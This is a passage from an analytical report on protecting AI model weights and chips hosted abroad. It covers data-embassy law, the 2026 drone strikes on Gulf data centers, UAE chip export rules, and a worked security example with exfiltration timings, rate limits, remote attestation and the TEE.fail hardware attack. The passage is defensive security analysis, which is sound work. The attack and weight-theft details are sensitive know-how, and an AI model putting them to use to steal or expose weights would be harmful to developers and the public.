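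The consultation closed on 14 May 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation*. An undated guide, CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, lists the draft as not enacted. No enactment was publicly known in early December 2026, so companies can't yet rely on any of these protections.

### Does the name mislead?

Jovan Kurbalija, a scholar of digital diplomacy, thinks the name "data embassy" is misleading. Yeong Zee Kin, a lawyer who heads the Singapore Academy of Law, argues in detail against the idea behind it in *Understanding Data Embassies and Corridors*. Yeong points out that many people assume data in such a site is subject only to the law of the country it came from, because they mistakenly believe an embassy is foreign soil. A data embassy that worked like a real one would leave the host's law in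 force and give the data's owner only a promise that the host will not look at the data and will protect it in storage and in transit.

Even the Luxembourg government's website wrongly describes the data centers as "sovereign territory" of the countries that own the data. The government's memorandum to parliament contradicts this, and so does the agreement, under which Luxembourg law applies where international and European law leave gaps. A company that relied on the website might not check which local laws still applied to its building, staff and power supply.

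A host can agree to give up more than the Vienna Convention requires. Bahrain did so when it gave foreign courts exclusive jurisdiction over customers' content, an arrangement no embassy has for its files. "Data embassy" is therefore a poor name for a real legal arrangement, and a careful lawyer will rely on the text of the treaty or law instead.

Yeong's second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a data breach may go without a criminal investigation. Customers can sue under their contracts, but a host that has set aside its own law may decline to investigate the crime. The foreign state whose law applies may not know that a customer chose its law, may never have agreed to investigate, or may have no practical way to gather evidence in another country.

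Bahrain's decree partly addresses this by requiring Bahraini authorities to enforce final foreign orders to disclose or preserve content. This helps once a foreign court knows what to ask for, but it doesn't give foreign investigators immediate access to the server room after a theft. If someone copied an American company's weights in Bahrain, the FBI would still need Bahrain's permission to question the staff who were on duty.

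Yeong would drop the embassy comparison for commercial data and instead have pairs of countries set up "data corridors", perhaps between special economic zones. The two countries would align their data protection rules with a neutral standard and agree in advance how to share evidence. This would help an online shop that constantly sends data across the border more than it would help the owner of model weights, who mainly wants them to stay where they are.

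Other critics accuse such schemes of "sovereignty washing", or advertising a government's control over data that others can still access. The charge is weak against Estonia's site, where Estonia owns the machines and may encrypt everything on them. It is stronger against a Saudi virtual hub, where a Saudi company would run the machines and the Saudi state could intervene. Defenders of the hubs can answer that some legal protection is better than none, which is true as long as the customer knows its limits.

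### A general treaty

Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia binds only those two countries. On the day parliament approved it, Fernand Kartheiser of the small ADR party proposed a motion calling on the government to seek changes to the international conventions. In the motion, kept in the file of the Chambre des Députés, he argued that the drafters of the 1961 Vienna Convention could not have foreseen digital data and that the new agreement could serve as a partial model.

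In 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consulting firm Bain published a framework for digital embassies. There have also been calls for a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies".

A general treaty would settle definitions and spare small states from negotiating agreements one at a time. But reciprocity, which helps protect embassies, would be weaker for data because a few countries would host most of the servers and a few others would own most of them. A host with no data abroad would have little to fear from retaliation. Concern for reputation, as in Luxembourg, might protect data better than reciprocity, but only in countries that want to make a business of hosting.

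### How well the models fit AI

Governments designed the Luxembourg agreements for backups of state data. The US government could use a similar agreement for its own copy of a model, since the agreements protect whatever the state stores on its own equipment. A company's weights would not qualify. The Luxembourg committee's minutes record that private companies cannot have the privilege given to Estonia.

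Two governments could agree to extend this protection to a named company, but the host would give up its power to search a profitable foreign business, a power it might need to investigate fraud or collect taxes. The host would probably want something in return, and it might also insist on the right to inspect everything except the machines that hold the weights.

A backup is also easier to protect than a working model because it can stay encrypted and offline for years. A model that serves customers has to be connected to them, and its weights have to be decrypted on the chips that run it. Estonia's precautions would suit a spare copy of the weights, but a company has little reason to keep one in a risky country.

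A large AI site would also be much bigger than Estonia's data embassy. Estonia rents space inside someone else's data center, and the committee heard that the hosting needed little room. A one-gigawatt AI site running at full power would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than all of Luxembourg. The host country would find it much harder to stay out of such a site, because its grid operator would want some control over the load and its fire service would need to know what was inside.

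The 120-day periods in the Gulf laws also suit data better than hardware, so an owner could get the weights out and still lose the chips. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to move over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Emptying a hall of 2,000 racks in 120 days would mean removing about 17 a day, each weighing more than a ton. Pinsent Masons describes the Saudi period as time to move data and services, and does not mention equipment.

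No hostile host has tested any of these arrangements. Luxembourg and Estonia both belong to NATO and the European Union, and neither is known to have used the arbitration clause. Years without trouble between two friendly governments are weak evidence of what would happen between unfriendly ones. A host's protection can also end quickly, as it did in 1979, when Iran's police were still protecting the US embassy three days before it was seized.

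## US-run data centers in the Gulf: the 2026 strikes and the Abu Dhabi campus

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Soon afterward another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Bahrain's cloud law puts foreign customers' data outside the jurisdiction of Bahraini courts, but neither that law nor an agreement like Luxembourg's protects a data center from attack by a third state.

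American and Emirati companies are building a much larger site in Abu Dhabi. No known treaty between the two countries protects it the way the Vienna Convention protects an embassy. The US government has relied mainly on the conditions it sets on chip exports to keep such sites secure, and it loosened those conditions considerably in July 2026.

### Damage and recovery

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that one landed near a site in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* identified the weapons used in the UAE as Shahed 136 drones, but said it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at the Bahrain site or at something else nearby. People in the UAE lost access to banking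 and food-delivery apps.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, physically separate sites that back each other up if one has a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that Iran's drones defeated the standard backup plans by disabling two of the UAE region's three zones at once. Customers were responsible for keeping their own copies farther away.

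AWS warned from the start that recovery would be "prolonged" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. AWS said most UAE customers had already restored their services elsewhere from backups or data they could still reach (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026).

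Iran may have hit the Bahrain sites again in July, after the ceasefire collapsed. Its Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure there with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim at the time (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). In its September notice, AWS described damage across several zones but did not make clear how much of it dated from July.

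A strike on a data center mainly threatens an AI developer's chips and its service to customers, because developers are unlikely to keep only one copy of a model. A company that had kept its only copy in Bahrain would have lost it for good. A strike could also make a model easier to steal, because firefighters, engineers and salvage crews have to enter the wrecked building quickly. Encrypting the disks, as Estonia can in Luxembourg, would reduce that risk.

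### Why Iran attacked

The Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March strikes. Iranian state television said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire*, by four lawyers at Mayer Brown (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026), reports that Iran also argued that the US military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

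*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, suggests that Iran had a broader aim of restoring deterrence by damaging the reputations of America's Gulf allies, using up their air defenses and imposing economic costs. That aim would apply whatever was on the servers. If RUSI is right, a company could refuse all military work and still lose a data center because the company is American and the host country depends on it.

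Iran's later threats fit that explanation. According to The Intercept (2026), Iranian news agencies published a list of sites belonging to Microsoft, Google and others and labeled them "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". In April the Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology companies across the region, including Nvidia and Apple.

The United States and Israel also reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March, including one said to be linked to the Revolutionary Guards, according to SMEX, a digital rights group. A direct link to Iran's armed forces would make that site easier to justify as a military target than a commercial cloud center. But the strikes would still make it harder for Washington to argue that all data centers should be off limits.

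### Whether the sites were lawful targets

Iran could lawfully attack the Amazon sites only if they contributed effectively to military action and damaging them offered a definite military advantage. The same test applies to an embassy building.

Amazon shares the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But a military contract with the owner is not enough to make a building a lawful target. According to the article in Just Security, the particular site must serve the military or be about to do so.

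They doubted that the Pentagon kept its most sensitive data in these buildings. US rules require cloud contractors to store military data inside the United States unless it is on Defense Department premises or an official authorizes an exception. Running AI models seemed a more likely use, because an army needs quick answers and so wants computers near the fighting. No public evidence shows that any of the armies involved stored sensitive data or ran AI models at the three sites.

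Before attacking, Iran also had to determine whether the data centers were military targets. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat a building as civilian, so it may not bomb a data center to find out what the center does. Iran's televised explanation is therefore a poor defense.

The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the sites were very likely purely civilian and that the attack was therefore unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) considers military use a serious legal argument in principle but finds no public proof of it at these sites. The evidence so far favors the view that Amazon's sites were civilian, though only the company and the governments concerned know what was running on the machines.

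If a military had been using part of a site, the other customers would be in a much worse legal position. The United States and Israel hold that military use can turn a whole indivisible building into a military objective, and that an attacker would then not have to weigh damage to civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees and would count that damage as civilian harm, which must not be excessive compared with the military gain. An American company therefore gets less protection under its own government's reading than under the Red Cross's.

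Even the stricter reading might not count most of the disruption. Lawyers generally agree that mere inconvenience, such as a day without a banking app, does not weigh against an attack. A failure that cut off medical care could count if the attacker could have foreseen it, but attackers can seldom know which services depend on which data center. The damage can also spread far. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) cites an accidental fire at one French data center in 2021 that took down more than 3.6 million web pages.

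Separating military from civilian work would reduce the danger to civilian customers. Amazon already makes self-contained data centers that the US military can set up on its own. Most cloud companies, however, keep customers on shared machines in the same building and separate them by software. Hickey and colleagues recommend physically separating military and civilian work where feasible, and telling possible attackers about the civilian services a site supports.

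Civilian staff can also lose their protection from attack, but only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An enemy might argue that an engineer who refines a model for choosing military targets is taking a direct part. A technician who replaces failed disks for a bank has much stronger legal protection, but a drone strike on the building could kill either of them.

### What a host owes a private site

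The UAE and Bahrain had no special duty to Amazon under Article 22. General international law expects a state to take reasonable care to protect foreigners and their property, which usually means ordinary policing. If a host fails to do so, the owner's home government has to bring the claim, and it may choose not to in order to stay on good terms with the host.

An investment treaty gives the company more control, because the company can usually take the host to arbitration itself. Many of these treaties promise foreign investors "full protection and security". The promise requires only reasonable care, much like the duty to protect an embassy, and it does not bar the host's police from entering.

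The standard comes partly from a dispute about a shrimp farm in eastern Sri Lanka. Asian Agricultural Products Ltd (AAPL), a Hong Kong company, owned nearly half of it. In January 1987, Sri Lankan security forces launched an operation against Tamil rebels in the area. The farm was destroyed and more than 20 of its workers died. AAPL blamed the security forces and sought about $8 million under Britain's investment treaty with Sri Lanka, which also covered Hong Kong.

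In *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* (1990), the tribunal held Sri Lanka liable, by two votes to one, for the loss of a company's farm because the government had not taken reasonable precautions. It rejected the company's argument that liability was automatic, and it found too little evidence to decide who had destroyed the farm. Before sending in troops, the government could have asked the farm's managers, who had already offered to cooperate, to remove the workers it suspected of helping the rebels. The tribunal awarded the company $460,000 plus interest.

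A data center's owner could use the same reasoning if the host's police ignored a warning of sabotage or its soldiers raided the site when a telephone call would have been enough. The reasoning would be less useful against a host that had tried and failed to stop a foreign drone.

In Bahrain, Amazon can rely on the US–Bahrain investment treaty, in force since 30 May 2001. Like other American treaties of its period, it requires Bahrain to give American investments full protection and security. Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* (2026) examines the treaty's separate article on war losses. Under that article, Bahrain must pay if its own forces seize an American investment, or destroy it without military necessity. For losses that others cause, it need only treat American owners as well as it treats Bahraini and other foreign ones.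 If Bahrain compensated a local company for drone damage but refused Amazon in a similar position, Amazon could bring a claim.

Without such discrimination, Amazon could probably win only by showing that Bahrain carelessly failed to protect the site. That would be difficult because Iran fired hundreds of drones and missiles at its neighbors, and a government short of interceptors could reasonably defend its airport or its people before a company's servers. Many investment treaties also let a state put its essential security interests first, which could limit a claim further.

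The United States has no investment treaty with the UAE. The two countries signed a trade and investment agreement in 2004, but it gives investors no enforceable protection. The more expensive American data centers are therefore being built in the country where their owners have weaker rights. A company can sometimes gain treaty protection by owning the site through a subsidiary in a third country that has an investment treaty with the UAE. It must do so early, because tribunals have refused claims from investors that reorganized when a dispute was already foreseeable.

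A contract with the Emirati government could fill part of the gap by setting out what protection the host will provide and sending disputes to arbitration. Courts in more than 170 countries can enforce the resulting awards, though a state may still claim immunity for many of its assets. The owner will also need careful contracts with its customers, who may demand compensation when the service stops. A cloud company could plausibly have called a drone strike unforeseeable before March 2026, but it would have trouble saying so about a contract it signs in the Gulf now.

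### The Abu Dhabi campus

President Trump and Emirati leaders announced the UAE–US AI Campus during his visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The original plan was for 5 gigawatts of computing capacity on ten square miles. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, so the campus's main developer is unusually close to the people who decide how to protect it.

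The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster. Under the plan announced in 2025, G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

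*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete, though this does not show how many chips are running in them. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) says that 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips are enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, the first two buildings might hold around 70,000 chips and the 1-gigawatt phase around 350,000.

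In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. It included a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). American troops are stationed at the base, and Iran attacked it during the war.

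The base may bring better air defenses nearby, but it is also a target for missiles. Amazon's first loss in Bahrain shows that a weapon can disable a data center without hitting it. Being near the base also weakens any argument that Iran would have no reason to consider the site a target.

By September the UAE was changing the plan. Reuters spoke to six people, including a US official and a Western diplomat, and four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single campus. The first phase would stay where it was, with some added protection from air attack. For the rest, officials were considering:

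- drone and missile interceptors, and equipment to jam drones' signals;
- underground halls, with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains;
- blast-resistant concrete;
- extra power and cooling systems.

Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

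Spreading the chips across more sites would limit what Iran could destroy in one drone attack. It would also add gates, guards and network links between sites, giving thieves more ways to reach the weights. The weights would be harder to protect, including from insiders, unless the UAE kept them at only a few of the sites.

The proposal to store military data in mountains also has a legal advantage. Iran would have less reason to call the commercial halls military objectives if the UAE kept military data away from them. If the UAE mixed the two, an attacker could cite the American reading of the law to justify striking an American company.

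### From licenses to a list of names

The United States does not own or police the campus. Its main power over the site comes from its control of the chips. Rules from the Biden administration required a license for every sale of advanced AI chips to the UAE, and a license can set conditions on how the buyer guards and uses the chips.

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to the whole world and, for the first time, controlled the export of model weights. The weight controls covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the controls on weights never had any practical effect.

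Despite that announcement, the government had still not removed the rule from the regulations, according to a July 2026 note by the law firm Covington. The Commerce Department has even used the rule's worldwide chip requirement as the legal basis for continuing to license some buyers in the UAE.

The US Commerce Department was slow to approve chip exports. In November 2025 it authorized up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 a year. The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them in full. Microsoft has said its licenses for the UAE imposed strong cybersecurity and national security conditions.

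G42 calls its arrangements for American chips a Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system that it says controls who can enter the sites and use the machines, in line with US export rules. The design resembles an embassy's restricted areas, but an embassy's security officer works for the sending state, whereas G42 would be checking itself, at least day to day. No independent audit of the system is known to be public.

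In July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced case-by-case licenses for the main buyers with a list of approved names. It gives its reasons in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Three kinds of recipient may now get advanced chips in the UAE without a license:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the defense ministry and armed forces. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify through this approval.
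- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42.** Their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the department decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Anyone else must get a license or ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide each request, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. Egan, Leiter and colleagues advise in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that exporters must check every final user of the chips as well as the buyer.

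The eight American companies can also import some controlled security equipment more easily, and the department gives thermal imaging cameras for data centers as an example. But the rule sets no standards for guards, locks or computer security, and it does not mention model weights.

Critics writing in Just Security argue that the rule change gives the UAE's government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to the most advanced American AI technology. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs objects to press reports of this kind because the rule widens exceptions for approved recipients but leaves the licensing system in place. The firm is right about the legal form, but the practical effect for G42 is closer to what the critics describe, at least until April 2027, because G42 can buy chips without accepting new license conditions.

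An exporter still needs a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. This rule lets Washington punish a seller who ignores signs of such use, but it does not provide the regular reports that Washington can require under a license.

### What the public can and cannot know

An embassy's exact defenses are secret, but the chain of command is public. Much less is known about the Abu Dhabi campus.

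| Subject | Public | Not known to be public |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Emirati officials are considering air defenses for the new sites | Who guards the gates, what arms they carry and who commands them |
| Weights | OpenAI is to help operate the first phase | Which models' weights will be there, who will hold the keys and who may enter those rooms |
| Inspections | The United States keeps an export control officer in the UAE | How often US officials visit the campus, whether they need permission and what they have found |
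| Customers | The United States names the companies that may receive chips without a license | Who rents computing time, and how G42 and the American operators check them |

Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a published guard schedule would help an attacker. But the United States could say whether its officials have a right to enter the campus and still keep the dates of their visits secret. One officer could hardly track 350,000 chips by visiting, so the United States presumably depends on companies' records.

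### The case for building in the Gulf

The Commerce Department begins its argument with the alliance, crediting the UAE with a key role in the war against Iran. It calls the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and puts Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. It also considers the UAE's export controls good enough to stop smugglers from exploiting the country's new status.

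Supporters can add that a refusal might have pushed the UAE toward Chinese technology. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed in 2025 to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for access to chips. American companies also gain a rich customer, cheap energy and a government eager to build.

The critics in Just Security estimate that before the war the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, compared with 24 in the United States. They assume a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs, excluding computers, and war insurance at 0.5% of the investment each year. On those assumptions, a data center in the UAE probably earns less than one in the United States. Insurance could cost less after a lasting peace, but the six-month delay alone would outweigh the UAE's two-month lead.

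### The case against

Just Security makes several objections to the July rule, which do not all have the same force.

The most obvious objection is that the rule encourages companies to build important infrastructure within easy reach of Iranian drones, and Amazon's losses strongly support it. Air defenses and underground halls would help, but they add to the cost of a site whose main attraction was that it would be cheap and quick to build.

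A second worry is that Chinese companies could rent chips remotely instead of importing them. License conditions used to limit such access, but they no longer apply to approved buyers. Supporters can point to the surviving rule on Chinese military use, but that rule depends on someone noticing who the customer really is. Some American officials are reluctant to leave that to G42 because of its reported past ties to the Chinese company Huawei.

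The critics also expect model weights to become harder to protect, because the US government now has less information about the sites and less legal authority over them. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen weights from a Gulf data center. But the owner may not know about a theft, as with the Moscow typewriters, and fewer reports make one easier to miss.

Finally, the critics say the United States got little in return. They found no new Emirati commitments on security, China or Russia in July, apart from a reported promise that Americans would own most of G42. This fits the Reuters account, because the UAE had made its promises about China a year earlier. Washington could have used the new concession to make those promises easier to verify.

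There is also a possible conflict of interest. Before the chip approvals of November 2025, Sheikh Tahnoun bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing does not prove that the purchase led to the approvals, but it gives a future administration a political reason to reopen the arrangement, which is a risk for any company planning to use the campus for decades.

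### What each government can withhold

The United States has the stronger position before the chips arrive, because the UAE cannot easily buy equally good ones elsewhere. Its position weakens once the chips are on Emirati land, using Emirati electricity and depending on Emirati police and air defenses. The United States also wants to keep using Al Dhafra Air Base and to keep Emirati investment in American projects, so it would hesitate to punish the UAE over a security lapse at a data center.

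Economists call this an obsolescing bargain. An investor can negotiate hard before building a mine or a factory, but not afterward. AI chips partly reverse the effect because they become outdated within a few years and the UAE will want new ones. The American operators also control the software, so they could stop updating a model or remove its weights if they still had access to the machines.

The United States could use future chip supplies to press the UAE for better guards or regular inspections. By approving G42 in advance, it gave up some of that leverage for nine months. The approval is due to expire on 6 April 2027, which will restore the leverage if the Commerce Department is willing to let the approval lapse. The department has not publicly defined what would make G42 an American company, or said whether the test will include better protection for the weights in G42's buildings.

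## Guarding US model weights and chips abroad: a worked example

Suppose a US company runs a 100-megawatt AI data center in a friendly country. The country has competent police, a US embassy and an American air base, but is within drone range of a hostile neighbor. The company uses the site to answer customers' queries, so it has to keep its model's weights there, in a 2-terabyte file.

At the rate Just Security gives, 100 megawatts can run about 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the price of 50,000 older H100 chips at roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. Even at that price, the site's chips would cost $875 million. New AI racks draw up to 130 kilowatts, so the site would have around 700 of them, with some power left for cooling.

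The site would also hold many copies of the weights, and a thief would need to steal only one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the usable memory of one Blackwell chip, the B200, as 183 gigabytes. One running copy of the model would therefore fill at least 11 chips, and the whole site could run about 3,000 copies at once.

### How fast a thief could copy the weights

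Copying time is file size divided by connection speed. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so copying that much over a connection that carries 10 billion bits (10 gigabits) a second takes 1,600 seconds.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours |
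| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |

A thief could shorten these times by first rounding the numbers in the file, which would shrink the file but make the model somewhat worse. At the top speed, the copying would finish before most duty officers had identified the cause of the alarm.

The company can gain time by limiting how fast the weights can be copied out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would confine the weights to isolated "weight enclaves" and use hardware to cap how much data can leave each second. Stealing the weights would then take too long to be practical, even if nobody noticed the theft. The draft comes from a nonprofit task force that works with security staff from leading AI companies. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. "SL5" is the highest of the five security levels that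 RAND defined in 2024.

The limit helps only if the weights are much larger than the answers the site sends out, and a big site sends out a lot. If each of the 35,000 chips produced 1,000 tokens a second (an assumed rate), their text would need about 1.3 gigabits a second. A thief using all of that bandwidth could copy the weights in three and a half hours. If the company divided the site into 20 enclaves, each with its own limit, copying them from inside one enclave would take about three days.

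No known US rule currently requires such a limit. According to CSIS, the January 2025 export rule would have required rate limits from companies that wanted broad permission to deploy chips abroad, but the US government never enforced it. The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson mentions limits only as an option for some high-security sites.

### Guards, doors and keys

A limit on the network would not stop intruders in the building from carrying the weights out on a drive. To stop them, the company must notice the break-in, decide to shut down, and erase the keys before anyone reaches a machine with readable weights.

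The company can make the encrypted file useless by erasing only its 256-bit key, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The embassy staff in Tehran had to shred their papers and ran out of time. Erasing the key does not protect the running copies, which are readable while the chips work on them, so the system must also wipe the chips' memory or cut the power at the racks. Cutting the site off from the grid would only start the backup generators.

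Suppose sensors at the fence raise the alarm within one minute, two officers need five minutes to check the cameras and agree to shut down, and the shutdown takes one more. The doors then have to hold for only seven minutes. The doors and vault in Tehran held against a crowd for about three hours, though trained attackers with cutting tools or explosives would get through faster. If the officers first have to wake an executive in California, the decision alone could take half an hour.

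OpenAI's rules for its own models show how slow a decision can be. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A thief copying the weights over a 10-gigabit connection would finish three minutes before that deadline, though the rule was not designed for break-ins. The shutdown itself can be quick. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision, and also halts it if the system itself fails.

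The officers should be willing to act on suspicion, because a false alarm would do little harm. Asad and Grunseid found that the encrypted path into each chip carries about 10 gigabytes a second, so refilling a chip's memory takes around 20 seconds. They did not time how long the company would then need to restart and recheck the machines, but even an hour's lost service would be less harmful than a stolen model.

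Thiergart and colleagues take their alarm response times from US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Responders have 5 minutes to arrive if the secrets are in the open, and 15 if staff have locked them in approved containers. A running model is closer to the first case. Even the American-trained police unit in Bamako took up to 10 minutes to travel two blocks, so the site would need its own responders.

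### An inner room for the model

At a US embassy, local guards never enter the rooms where staff handle codes. A data center can keep its weights from local staff in a similar way, even when those staff look after the machines. In the example it would work like this:

1. The company encrypts the weights in the United States and sends only the encrypted file abroad.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip. Engineers call this remote attestation.
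3. A computer in the United States checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key.
4. The chips decrypt the weights in protected memory that the server's administrators cannot read, and encrypt whatever they send to one another.
5. The key expires after a few minutes unless the American computer renews it. If the connection fails or the company refuses to renew, the servers erase the key, wipe their memory and stop.

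The fifth step is a choice made for this example. It prevents an attacker from keeping the model running by cutting the cable to the United States. But it also lets anyone who cuts the cable take the service offline, so the site would need several separate connections.

The middle steps are called confidential computing, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks fourth in importance among its proposals. Asad and Grunseid, whose firm Confidential.ai works on this technology, tested it on one machine with eight chips. It slowed a well-configured model by about 1–3% when answering queries and 10–13% in training. Some standard software settings increased the slowdown for queries to 30–40%. At a 3% slowdown, the example site would lose the work of about 1,050 chips, which would be worth $26 million at H100 prices. The tests did not measure whether the protection would stop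 an attacker.

Holding the keys in the United States also helps against legal orders from the host government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those accounted for 48% of the investment. The figures are rough and end in 2024. The United States can claim authority over these companies because they are American, while the host can claim it because the data centers are on its territory. If both governments gave orders about the example site, its local manager could not hand the host a key that only headquarters had.

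### What the encryption does not stop

The system is most vulnerable to someone who can open a server. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) concerns an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, who attached a device to the connection between a processor and its memory. They recorded encrypted data as it passed and built a dictionary that decoded some of it. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on the processor's protection. A technician who could do this might get the computer in America to send a key to a tampered server.

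Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to withstand attacks that need physical access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that a buyer must therefore judge the site separately from the attestation. Encryption reduces the number of people the company has to trust, but the company still needs a locked room and reliable staff.

Withholding the decryption keys works best against an open seizure. If soldiers storm the site, the company stops renewing the keys, leaving them with encrypted disks. But if the host recruits a technician to tamper with one server, the company may keep renewing the keys for months without noticing.

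Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response. They also want each chip to control access to its own memory, whereas Blackwell still relies on the server's main processor for that. A subtler gap is that an attacker might combine several approved operations to leak data that none would leak alone. They warn in the draft that new hardware features take years to develop, so a company building today will have to work with incomplete protection.

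Staffing is also a problem. Under the draft, two people with the highest clearance must be present in a secure area at all times and must escort everyone else. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in very large AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so escorts would be in frequent demand. The draft still leaves open how to vet staff who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether a private company can vet anyone well enough without government help.

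The example site could not meet the full draft standard, because it serves customers over the internet and the standard forbids outside connections. The secure inference centers RAND proposes have a similar drawback, though RAND believes proven technology is good enough to build them today. A company that wants ordinary customers could keep its best model at home and run an older or smaller one abroad.

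Other standards offer less help. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used standards were not designed for AI training. For example, they give too little guidance on checkpoints, the saved states from which a company can resume an interrupted training run. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. The foundation recommends strict protection for the network that administrators use to control machines remotely, which matters here because that network could carry the shutdown order or an attack. New standards are on the way. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists talks on a government framework, a RAND standard for the third security level and the SL5 draft.

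### Why chips need a different answer

Erasing the keys does not disable the chips. A government or militia that seized the site could load other software, including any model whose weights are public. The company could not evacuate the chips either, since 700 racks at about 3,000 pounds each weigh roughly 1,000 tons. Its staff could try to wreck them, but nobody would destroy $875 million of equipment on a suspicion, and if they waited until they were sure the site would be seized, they might not have enough time.

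The company can insure the chips, though. At the 0.5% annual rate assumed in Just Security for war insurance in the Gulf, insuring them would cost about $4.4 million a year. The company can also reserve capacity in another country so that customers would have slower service rather than none.

As in Abu Dhabi, the host's need for newer chips would discourage it from seizing the ones already there. CSIS cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group, that AI hardware doubles in performance every 1.9 years, so after four years the captured chips would have about a quarter of the performance of new ones. That prospect would deter a government more than a militia, and it would not deter a hostile neighbor that only wanted to destroy the chips with drones.

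### American nuclear bombs on European bases

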